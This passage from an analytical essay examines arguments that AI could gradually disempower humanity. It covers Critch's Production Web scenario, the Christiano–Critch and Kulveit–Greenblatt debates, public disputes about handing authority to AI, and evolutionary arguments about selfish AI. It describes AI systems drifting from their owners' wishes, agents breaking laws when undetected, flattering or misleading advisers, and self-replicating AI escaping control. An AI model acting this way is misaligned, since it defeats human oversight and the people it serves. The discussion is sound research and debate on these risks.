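In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes how a group of companies could take control away from people without any single company or AI system being the cause. He calls a process agent-agnostic if it reaches the same result no matter who carries out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The people in front choose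 the route, but it doesn't much matter who they are. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be an easier way to keep one member away from the restaurant than persuading that member alone. Critch thinks that fixing or shutting down one AI system or company may likewise fail to stop a dangerous process.

He illustrates this with a story called the Production Web. In version 1a, technology companies sell software that analyses a business and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff for them, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until together they can operate without outside input. They supply people with cheap goods, so regulators and courts struggle to show that anyone has been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies are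 working against humanity's long-term interests, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland, and humanity dies out.

Critch then changes who does what, and when:

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that software takes over first | Management | Engineering | Management |
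| Jobs that follow | Engineering | Management | Engineering |
| Banks | Companies bypass them with digital currencies | As in 1a | Some banks automate to keep up |
| Governments | Lose track of the companies' dealings | As in 1a | Demand more reports, then relax the rules to compete with laxer countries |
| Ending | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

The order of events in 1a and 1b makes no difference because any work that people still do becomes the next bottleneck. Suppose that filling a customer's order takes managers ten days and engineers another ten. A firm that automates either job first halves the time, but it will then lose orders to a firm that automates both.

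Critch wrote the same ending into every version, so the agreement between them isn't evidence that the ending is likely. He suggests that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably do so because the market forces seem realistic. The argument therefore depends on whether competition is that strong and that hard to escape. Christiano has replied that owners could prevent such an outcome if their AI systems did what the owners wanted.

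Critch also describes a war in which the outcome is the same whether people or machines launch the retaliation. Two countries threaten to annihilate each other if attacked, and one country's detection system malfunctions and gives a false alarm. Everyone dies whether the system retaliates automatically or officers read the alarm and retaliate as instructed.

Critch explains why such processes are robust by comparing competition to a control loop, which corrects departures from a set course. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold, regardless of who opened the window. Similarly, if one company slows down to keep people in charge, faster companies take its customers, and overall production keeps speeding up. Someone who understands the loop can predict that automation will spread, even without knowing which firm or profession will be next.

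Critch declines to call the process an agent because he thinks that would cause more confusion than it is worth. This choice is partly a matter of definition, since a market might count as an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test: different companies would prosper if different things were profitable. But no part of the Production Web needs to predict or prefer a world without people. People can warn a planner or bargain with it, but they have to change what is profitable to redirect competition.

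Critch thinks that blaming the companies is compatible with blaming the competition between them, just as a body can be described in terms of chemistry or biology. The first explanation suggests giving every company and AI system strong preferences against sidelining people, and the second suggests reducing the pressure to produce. He considers both useful and arguably necessary. He also notes that some agent-agnostic processes are beneficial, and endorses a proposal to use market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

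### What the argument needs besides selection

Companies have competed for centuries without removing people from control, so selection among them can't be the whole explanation. Whether or not the systems plan, gradual loss of control also requires capable AI, delegation, weak coordination, and pressure that outlasts attempts at correction.

AI must be able to do nearly all the work that gives people influence, at a competitive price. It has made a lot of progress in software. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September. The Production Web requires much more, including robots that can build almost anything from raw materials.

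Loss of control also requires people to delegate authority, not just work. An engineer who reads Claude's code and can reject it still has authority over it, but has less if there is too much code to read. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Being Against Handoverism* that people already give AI some power to decide whenever they use a coding agent. Most of this power is easy to take back. Delegation becomes a loss of control when nobody understands the work well enough to do it, or when any company that took the power back would fail.

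When coordination is weak, any company or country that holds back puts itself at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more a restriction costs a company, the more it gains by evading it, and that countries which give up the economic benefits of AI may fall behind those that don't. They therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026), citing *The Information*, reported that Sam Altman told OpenAI staff in October that the company couldn't give up its competitive position while waiting for others to coordinate. He favoured an international regulator, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body, so there is some coordination. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, observes that companies say only the government can slow them down, the government leaves the pace to the market, and both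 point to a race with China. He considers the idea that nothing can be done a myth.

The last condition could turn a harm into a lasting loss. In the earlier example of product tests, staff remained just as able to remove flattery however widely it had spread. But in Kulveit and colleagues' account, the spread of AI weakens the people who would repair the harm, because companies use their growing wealth to influence regulation and public opinion.

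Suppose, using the same arithmetic as in the product tests, that some firms operate without effective human oversight, and that their advantage increases the ratio of these firms to other firms by 5% a year. Each year, regulators restore oversight at 6% of them, which is enough to make them gradually disappear. But suppose also that once they make up half of all firms, their lobbying cuts the regulators' rate to 2%. If a boom or a war leads the government to suspend enforcement for long enough that their share passes one half, enforcement resumes at the weaker rate and the share settles at about 58%. Restoring oversight at nearly 5% of these firms a year would be enough to reverse the change, and the regulators could easily have done that before their rate was cut.

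These numbers are invented, and so is the assumption that lobbying would weaken enforcement so much. The example shows only that selection can produce a lasting change without foresight if it also weakens the means of correcting that change.

### Local plans and the overall result

Both accounts involve some planning. The software in Critch's Production Web has "planning capabilities", and it recommends decisions because it predicts they will be profitable. In a faster version, automated organisations learn to predict how human institutions will behave. They leak information to make companies more willing to deal with them, and give homeowners free cars and yachts to discourage support for regulation.

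Kulveit and colleagues hold that people could lose influence without any "deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", because people and institutions follow their own incentives. But following incentives usually involves planning. A manager who replaces a department with software has compared the costs, and a lobbyist is trying to influence a particular law. In both accounts, then, having no planner means that nobody plans the overall result.

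Kenton and colleagues' test can help distinguish such local plans from a plan to disempower people. Suppose an automated manager learned that people would keep control of the economy whatever the manager did. If it were only trying to fill orders quickly, it would keep placing the same orders with the same suppliers, but if it had placed those orders to weaken people's control, it would have no reason to continue.

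The two accounts also differ in how much local planning they need. Systems that rely on trained habits could take over much routine work, such as translating documents or handling insurance claims, so wages and tax revenue could change considerably without AI that plans. Such systems seem less able to run a mining company through an unfamiliar kind of shortage. The Production Web, in which companies operate without people and people can no longer stop them, therefore probably needs systems that plan, even though none of them has to aim at that outcome.

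### Deliberate handover

People could also choose to give up control. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes "handoverism" as the view that humanity should survive but entrust its direction to AI. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. If a government acted on this view, the loss of control would have a planner, because somebody would have foreseen and chosen the result.

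In November 2026, heads of AI companies publicly disagreed about whether people should hand authority to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less once the cars are safer drivers than they are. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society.

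Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. Castro (2026) reports in Newsweek (*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*) that Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month.

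The chief executives agree in public that AI should not govern. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But in the accounts by Critch and by Kulveit and colleagues, people could lose control even if all these executives are sincere, as long as their companies keep automating tasks because their rivals do. Amodei has complained that rival executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

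His own distinction between giving AI tasks and letting it govern is hardest to apply to a gradual process. A ministry might let software assess taxes one year and draft the budget a few years later, without any minister proposing that AI should govern. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science, which could happen without any formal transfer of power. Amodei recognises some of this danger. He wants meaningful human supervision when AI helps to build more advanced AI, and accepts that companies may sometimes need to slow or stop a deployment.

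Some people who expect a handover to AI think humans will delegate control under pressure. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he didn't prefer rule by AI but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed. Ball similarly says that people in the industry expect this outcome because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. This belief can help bring the outcome about, since people are less likely to resist what they think they can't prevent.

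A deliberate handover requires a decision, so voters can demand to know its terms and try to block it. Delegation under competitive pressure may never produce a proposal that anyone can vote down, so stopping it means changing the conditions that make each further step advantageous. Such delegation can also lead to a formal handover. A government that no longer employs anyone who can run its tax system might pass a law putting AI in charge of it, long after losing any real choice.

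## Whether AI systems that obey their users would stop the erosion

Some critics argue that if AI systems did what their owners wanted, people would see the erosion coming and stop it. They therefore suspect that accounts of people losing control to AI systems that don't plan assume, without saying so, that the systems pursue something other than what their owners want. For example, a government that could no longer run its own tax system might still have software that did exactly what ministers asked. The ministers could tell it to explain the system, train new staff and hand the work back.

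The critics mean intent alignment between one AI system and one person or organisation, which AI researchers call single-single alignment. It doesn't cover how systems with different owners treat one another, and defenders of the no-planner story think much of the danger comes from those interactions.

### Christiano's questions

Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on 31 March 2021, and Christiano questioned it at length in the comments. Critch describes the companies in his Production Web scenario as roughly maximising production, but adds that their true objectives were encoded in opaque networks trained for productive business. Christiano thought this conceded that the companies were misaligned. He argued that a company aligned with its shareholders would automate just as fully and trade just as fast, but would use the proceeds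 for its shareholders. He asked at what point such a company would start using its resources against them.

His question separates making money from deciding what to do with it. Suppose two mining companies run identical software, except that one company's also has a standing instruction to pay out profits, or stop, whenever the owners ask. The instruction costs almost nothing until the owners use it, so competition gives the company little reason to remove it. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, also read the stories as ordinary misalignment. She added that owners with obedient AI systems could ask them to work out how to cooperate with other owners' systems.

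One commenter doubted that companies aim to benefit their shareholders even today, arguing that they aim to raise the share price instead. A woman who owns shares in a chemical company gains when it saves money by polluting a river, but the pollution harms her if she lives nearby. An AI system that raised the share price this way would be obeying the company while harming one of its owners.

Christiano also thought that keeping human values would cost too little to matter. Suppose people save 99% of their income on average, while one group saves only 95% and spends the rest on things it values. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the group's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is closer to a third, which helps his case. But the result depends heavily on how much less the group saves. A group that saved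 only 50% would lose about 99% of its share over the same period.

Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years. He described two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture forms that puts efficient business first, and it spreads so gradually that the leaders of A and B never meet about it. The subculture makes A more productive, A begins to threaten B, and B lets a similar subculture grow to keep up. The technology obeys its users throughout, but the users who care least about keeping people in control gain power. Eventually they lose control too, through carelessness or by choice.

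This version of the argument doesn't require AI systems to disobey, so it answers the objection if it holds. Christiano asked why people who care about human flourishing would fall behind people who care only about power, since both can invest equally hard. Critch replied that those who care about flourishing would often find it easiest to invest in the power-seekers' businesses or copy them. He also used an argument from Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that groups with uniform values may coordinate better than groups with mixed ones.

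Christiano objected that selection would work against this kind of coordination. If some American manufacturers gave their best methods to Chinese ones to increase production, they would lose business to American manufacturers that charged for theirs. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less when both gained from it. But companies that served their shareholders could make the same deal, so it gives no special advantage to companies that put production first. Critch gave no example that answered this objection, and the two-cultures story is weaker without one.

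### The automated chief executive

Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive, seeing where things were heading, wouldn't sit down with the board and say so. Critch answered with an example:

1. A board appoints an AI system as chief executive. It makes decisions the board is happy with, given the market, although it isn't perfectly aligned.
2. The board holds regular check-ins, and its comments bring the system's decisions closer to what it wants.
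3. The check-ins make the company slower than its rivals, so the board tells the system to act without them more often.
4. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. The board tells it to go ahead anyway.
5. Other boards do the same. Each wishes the rest would stop, but they can't agree on a way to stop together. Critch mentions antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as one obstacle.
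6. The companies manage to strike bargains about simple aims, such as producing more, and fail to strike them about complicated ones, such as protecting human values. The systems drift further from what people want, and each board has approved every step.

The chief executive doesn't need a plan to disempower anyone, but the board does plan, because it foresees that fewer check-ins will lead to worse decisions and accepts this to stay in business.

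Critch argued that alignment is a matter of degree. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 remains 1. If each decision preserved 99.99% of a company's fidelity to its board, half the fidelity would be gone after about 7,000 decisions. This assumes that the losses accumulate and nobody repairs them. A check-in after every 1,000 decisions that restored full fidelity would keep it above 90%, so the check-ins matter much more than the small loss per decision.

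Christiano disagreed that such a system was only slightly misaligned. He considered a system that keeps someone content with each decision while drifting away from what they really want a "paradigm example" of misalignment. He argued that a system is misaligned if it will return its owner's property only when the owner checks on it every day, and that alignment research exists to prevent this.

Another commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano were imagining different check-ins. If a small team could correct the system in a couple of days, Critch would be right that it was nearly aligned. If correcting it took a large fraction of the original training effort, Christiano's description would fit better. Companies could measure how much effort the correction takes. An annual meeting at which the system warned of a coming catastrophe would take a fast company almost no time, so lack of time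 can't explain why a board never hears the warning. The example is more convincing if the board hears the warning and carries on because its rivals do.

### A failure to bargain

In that case, better information may not help. Suppose two boards each choose whether to keep their check-ins. The table shows the first board's yearly payoff in made-up units.

| | Other board keeps check-ins | Other board drops them |
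|---|---|---|
| First board keeps check-ins | 3 | 1 |
| First board drops check-ins | 4 | 2 |

The first board does better by dropping its check-ins, whatever the second does, and the second faces the same choice. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. An honest AI adviser could explain this to both boards without changing either's best choice.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that real competitors usually face such choices repeatedly. Suppose each board keeps its check-ins as long as the other does, and drops them for good if the other ever cheats. A board that cheats then gets 4 once and 2 every year afterwards, instead of 3 every year. With these numbers, cooperation can last if each board values next year at least half as much as this one. Each board must also be able to see quickly whether the other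 has cheated. Cooperation fails if one year without check-ins gives a company such a lead that it need not fear retaliation.

Another critic of Critch argued that governments would step in long before the end of the Production Web. In 2021 the United States and China had economies of more than $20 trillion and $14 trillion, and countries this powerful have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. The critic thought a handful of governments could force a slowdown if only their AI advisers didn't lie about an approaching catastrophe, and that bargaining among so few would be feasible. The critic conceded that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers.

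Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would keep giving up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance that a single system or group would take over the world at no more than about 3%. Neither figure came from a model. The critic replied that the great powers might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but probably wouldn't, and that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the danger.

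Critch agreed with a summary drafted for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, that his Production Web story depended on failures of both intent alignment and coordination, and that it would be implausible if either failure were much less severe. The charge is therefore partly correct, since the Production Web isn't a story in which perfectly obedient AI leads to extinction. Critch's real disagreement with Christiano was over which failure additional researchers should work on.

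### Honest advisers

Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger claim than the one Critch settled for. After they published *Gradual Disempowerment* in 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised Christiano's objection again in the comments. A co-author confirmed that, in their view, even giving everyone a fully aligned AI representative wouldn't necessarily stop the erosion.

Greenblatt argued that if AI can be aligned with its users at little extra cost, people who run organisations will ask their AI systems what different ways of governing those organisations would lead to, and will reject any that would leave humans with no power. Shareholders can vote against arrangements that would disempower them, and if some organisations go astray, the rest of society can use the courts. He thought all this requires only that powerful people want to stay powerful, without any agreement among them.

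Owners would not have to slow their companies down either. A defender of the paper had objected that AI would soon be able to simulate a human meeting in seconds, so a company that waited hours or weeks for people to decide would be committing "organizational suicide". Greenblatt replied that people could let AI make the decisions, as long as people determined how to spend the profits. He had in mind advice about who holds power, which owners need much less often than decisions about suppliers or prices.

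Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, replied that Greenblatt overestimated how much control individuals have even now. He argued that organisations develop and deploy most AI, and that they serve people less well than they appear to. A chief executive or prime minister gets power, status and money from an institution, and in return mostly does what keeps it going. An AI system loyal to the institution could strengthen it against everyone, including its nominal leader.

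Kulveit imagines someone asking a helpful, honest AI about the trend. The AI politely confirms that people are losing power and that only a massive reform of government would prevent this. But it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and government-aligned overseers are monitoring the AI, so it offers some mental health advice instead.

The assistant's honesty is of little use to the user. Greenblatt could reply that the assistant isn't aligned with its user at all, since someone else has decided what it may help with. He had already accepted that aligning every AI system with, say, the mission of a non-profit organisation would be dangerous. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whose wishes AI systems will follow. The companies that sell chatbots to the public also limit what users can ask of them, partly for good reasons, so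 it isn't safe to assume that each person will get a representative loyal only to them.

The defender who had raised the problem of slow meetings also proposed a simple model. Two teams, each made up of people and an AI, compete for a week, and only the more powerful team survives. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible. Team B asks for the same, but only if its people are certain to stay in charge. The defender expected Team A to survive, but with its people no longer in charge.

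Greenblatt questioned the assumption that only one team survives, then changed the model so that the answer would not depend on it. He let B start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely. If alignment is solved, B's AI can pursue power just as A's does while leaving the final say to people, so B wins almost half the time. If alignment isn't solved, B spends a month working on it, with a 50% chance of success. B then finishes ahead only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens in a third of cases, and its alignment work succeeds in half of those, so it has a one in six chance of winning with people in charge. That is bad, but Greenblatt saw it as a failure to align AI, not as gradual disempowerment.

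He thought the main question was whether keeping people in charge puts a group at a disadvantage once or permanently. Two groups that start equal and differ by a single month's delay may remain nearly equal for decades. If instead the odds shift against the careful group by 5% every year, its share of the economy falls from half to 5% in about 60 years. The defender expected a permanent disadvantage because owners must be able to check that a system is aligned, and thorough checks would stay expensive even if every system passed them, so people willing to skip them would always be ahead.

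### Advice that people don't want

Greenblatt's argument also requires people to want the truth and act on it. One commenter on the paper argued that an AI system that satisfies the preferences of unwise people won't create wisdom from nothing, and called this the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". Someone may want to stay safe in the long run, but also to keep cherished beliefs and avoid upsetting anyone. When these wishes conflict, no assistant can satisfy them all, and one that follows the immediate wishes may ruin the person even though it did what they preferred.

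Developers could build AI that gives more weight to the wishes people would endorse after reflection. But then the developers would decide which wishes count, and the system would change its users instead of just obeying them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly sceptical of the paper but describes a scenario along these lines. About 20 companies develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for particular markets. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned, and people who deploy them freely gain an advantage. These people come to believe that AI deserves to follow its own preferences, or that events 20 years away don't matter. They prefer assistants that play down the risks, and companies sell them these. People who still want the truth can buy honest assistants, but they start fewer AI companies, and those who do start one gradually adopt the beliefs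 that justify the business.

This is selection among people's beliefs as well as among products. The beliefs spread because they suit the people who prosper, even if nobody spreads them for that purpose. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users approved of conversations that had apparently misled them, which is a little evidence for the first step. But accepting a flattering answer about one's own life is very different from a nation refusing to hear that human control is ending. The notes describe the scenario as possibly plausible, not likely.

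They also argue that a slow process would give people years to study it and respond with the help of powerful AI. Millions of AI systems working more than a hundred times as fast as people could do alignment research in that time. If they were aligned enough to help, they would probably improve matters further, and if they were sabotaging the work, the danger would come from AI that plans against people. AI that stays somewhat misaligned, without getting better or worse, might therefore be rare. This reply depends on people using the time, and it is weakest if those who would correct the problem lose influence in the meantime.

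### Power held by a few people or by no one

Separating two outcomes clarifies much of the argument. In one, most people lose their influence, but some owners, executives or officials can still redirect the AI systems. In the other, nobody can redirect them, including those formally in charge.

One participant in the 2025 debate compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. Company A pays $5,000 for a human worker and $5,000 for five automated workers, while company B has ten automated workers. The participant argued that investors would prefer B, so A would go bankrupt even if its AI were perfectly obedient. Greenblatt didn't dispute that people might quickly lose their jobs. But he said that food for everyone costs only about 1% of world output, and that company B's owners could cheaply keep everyone else alive. The first participant concluded that most people would have lost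 control and a few would have kept it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the same argument about income. If people no longer earn wages and AI systems can't own anything, all income goes to the humans who own capital. Even if AI systems did earn wages, companies could build more computers until competition drove those wages down to the cost of running the computers, and governments could tax what remained. According to the notes, a small number of people would still end up with most of the wealth, but it is hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose power when they could ask a truthful AI what was about to happen to them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that if alignment is solved, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

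Another critic asked Kulveit and colleagues for a simple story in which each step was plausible. The critic wanted to know how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to stop if everyone were starving while the economy built gold statues of AI gods. One of the co-authors had said earlier in the exchange that the barrier against rights for AI was the most likely to give way first. If AI systems could own property, income would no longer have to reach any person. This could happen, but it would require a change in the law that people could see coming and refuse.

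The critics have the stronger argument about whether everyone would lose power, at least until someone explains how that could happen with AI systems that obey their users. But a nurse who owned no shares still could not steer or correct the systems that shaped her life, and it might make no difference to her whether some billionaire could. The notes also acknowledge that power could become concentrated without anyone trying to seize it, if owners let markets take their course. Selection would then have disempowered most people, while a few could still reverse the result but might choose not to.

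If a few people hold the power, the rest can try to spread ownership, strengthen voting rights or break up companies. Replacing the people at the top would change very little if nobody holds the power, and the companies or countries would need to agree on limits that bind all of them.

### Resistance as a correcting force

So far both sides have mostly discussed what owners and governments would do. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios treat the rest of society as onlookers. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh describe only feedback that makes the danger grow, as when job losses reduce people's political influence and weaker influence leads to more job losses. In his view, they leave out feedback that would limit the danger, such as strikes,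 protest movements and hostile voters.

Critch describes a control loop that pushes towards automation, and Jedlička asks about a second loop that pushes the other way. If the second loop exists, whether people keep control would depend on which is stronger.

Jedlička gives several reasons to expect resistance. People react to what they believe about a technology, so layoffs that the public blames on AI can start a movement even if bad management caused them. Psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to recover it. AI now threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation, and the Writers Guild of America has already gone on strike over rules for AI. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and ways of absorbing job losses.

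Unlike selection, people can resist a harm before it arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of transformative AI is strong enough to change how people develop and govern it. A warning about disempowerment might therefore prevent it. This makes the gradual scenarios harder to judge by whether they come true, because a good warning that people heeded would look like a false alarm.

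Jedlička's history is better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did so in the 1830s, but he acknowledges that the direct effects were often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power and delay change for decades. Some people will defend AI because their jobs depend on it or because they are attached to it, as some users were to GPT-4o. The gradual scenarios also include some resistance. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help states suppress unrest. In one version of Critch's Production Web, people appeal to their governments to shut the companies down, but no government can do so without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them for survival. Jedlička's complaint is more convincing as a point about how strong the resistance might be and how early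 it might come.

Local opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, shows how hard this is to judge. Residents of many American towns have fought plans for new ones, often because they fear higher electricity bills or heavy water use, and developers have dropped some of the plans.

Such campaigns are evidence against the view that the public is passive. Residents use ordinary institutions to oppose a wealthy industry, and they target data centres, which AI companies can't do without. But their complaints are mostly about the buildings. A resident can see a data centre and knows which council approved it. It is much harder to organise against a ministry's growing reliance on software it can't check, because there is no site or planning application to object to.

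A company can also build somewhere else. If ten towns refuse and the eleventh accepts, AI is delayed and the land perhaps costs more. Critch's straggler on the way to the restaurant is a fair comparison, since stopping one member of the group doesn't change where the group is going. Resistance would be correcting the process only if construction fell across the country, or if companies offered terms they would otherwise have refused, such as outside control over how they use the computers.

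In the earlier model of product tests, the flattering version reached half of users after 94 rounds. Resistance that halved its advantage would delay this until round 186, and resistance would prevent it only by cancelling the advantage. Opposition to particular data centres seems more likely to cause a delay. A delay can still help if people use it to write laws, negotiate treaties or improve methods of checking AI. But people may waste it, and residents who complained about water may lose interest once a company finds another way to cool its machines.

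### What each side would have to show

Those who think obedient AI would stop the erosion have to show that a system still does what its owners want after a long chain of delegated decisions, and that owners can confirm this without falling behind competitors who don't check. They also have to show that people with power would ask for unwelcome advice and act on it. They need some reason to expect agreements that the parties can monitor where one owner can't solve the problem alone.

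Those who think selection pressure is enough have to describe a specific choice in which an obedient system follows its owner's instructions but reduces the owner's power, then estimate how much a competitor gains from making that choice. Critch's example of an automated chief executive is a start, but it includes no such estimate. If they claim that everyone loses control, they must also explain how the richest and most powerful people lose it. They don't need that explanation for the weaker claim that most people lose control, which many of their critics already accept.

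Most of these disagreements are about facts, though nobody can settle them yet. They concern how burdensome check-ins will be, whether keeping people in charge will remain a disadvantage, how well AI systems will forecast political trouble, and whether resistance will spread or companies will find ways around it.

The rest of the disagreement depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that a system follows its latest instructions, the automated chief executive is aligned and the erosion can continue. If it means that a system serves what its owners would want after full reflection, the critics are right almost by definition, because hardly anyone would want to be disempowered and a bad outcome would count as proof that the AI was misaligned. Christiano sometimes comes close to arguing this way. An intermediate meaning is that a system tells its owners the truth and gives back control whenever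 they ask. Even then, the owners might not ask in time, or might be unable to take control back without falling too far behind rivals who did not.

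## When selection favours AI that serves people

Obedient AI will stay common only if obedience helps AI systems spread, or at least doesn't hold them back. Price's equation is neutral between obedience and disobedience, and which one spreads depends on what people buy, copy and switch off. Researchers who apply evolutionary theory to AI disagree about which to expect.

### Selfish AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are essentially variation, scoring and copying. AI development meets all three, because companies run many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy the ones that succeed.

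Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it helps a system's own information spread, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour doesn't require intent. For example, lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals because lions that do so leave more offspring than lions that care for all cubs alike.

His main argument is that constraints put an AI agent at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, and more. It may seldom break the law, but it earns more whenever it can profit from doing so undetected. Companies then adopt the more profitable agent, so one developer building a scrupulous agent doesn't solve the problem.

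This depends on how often people catch the offender. If an illegal shortcut earns 10 and the fine is 100, an agent that always takes the shortcut gains on average only if the chance of a fine is below 10%. Above that, selection favours the law-abiding agent. An agent that could tell which shortcuts were worth the risk would do at least as well as the law-abiding agent in either case, but it would have to predict consequences. That version of Hendrycks's argument therefore relies on systems that plan.

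Hendrycks also defines selfishness very broadly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, describes selfish traits as those that expand AI's influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI system that helps people develop more intelligent AI which happens to be harder to interpret. Hendrycks himself says that an AI system which takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. Showing that selection favours selfish AI is much easier if "selfish" includes systems that do exactly what their customers ask.

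### Domesticated AI

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied that AI is more like a domesticated animal than a wild one. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have chosen many dogs for meekness and obedience, and have killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, which produced the opposite of selfishness.

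Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats, which mostly choose their own mates, only partly qualify. AI systems fully qualify so far, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, exists because OpenAI developed it, not because GPT-4 made slightly altered copies of itself that competed without people choosing among them.

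Boudry and Friederich argue that the result of domesticating AI depends on what the breeders want, and that most buyers, companies and regulators don't want an AI system that seeks power. They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems to be lethal.

They also argue that market competition need not make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. But everyone hears about a plane crash and knows which airline was responsible. Competition rewards safety less when failures are harder to see. For example, a person who ends a marriage on a chatbot's bad advice may never blame the chatbot, and other customers won't hear about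 it.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) also expects chatbots to lack selfish drives, but for a different reason. Living things must keep rebuilding themselves to survive, and natural selection has given them preferences that help them do this. An animal that dislikes bitter berries spits them out before the poison can kill it. Such a preference is called a vicarious selector because it rules out a bad choice before natural selection does. A language model produces text for other people and takes its goals from their prompts, so Heylighen sees nothing that would give it a drive to survive or dominate.

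This answers the fear that chatbots secretly want power, but not Hendrycks's argument, which doesn't require them to want anything. The idea of a vicarious selector also fits chatbot training fairly well, because a preference model rejects unpopular replies before customers see them, much as taste rejects the berry. Unlike taste, which protects the animal that has it, a preference model protects the product's popularity, which may or may not be good for the customer.

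*Evolvable AI* (April 2026), by two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, makes a distinction similar to Boudry and Friederich's. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment without human control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes one of their examples, Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, and then parasites of those parasites, although none of the programs could plan.

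Both camps agree that AI systems reproducing outside human control would be dangerous. According to HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. They warn that imperfect attempts to remove escaped systems would select for those hardest to remove, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry would also ban self-replicating AI agents, but he expects any that escape to cause a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has never led to catastrophe.

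Researchers disagree about whether the domestication of AI will last. Müller and colleagues argue that farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour, which made them no harder to control, whereas people breed AI for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control animals. Boudry answers that chess computers have far surpassed human players and are no harder to control than before. But a chess computer can only choose chess moves, while a general AI agent can write software and persuade people, and both abilities could help it avoid control.

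### Whether pleasing people protects them

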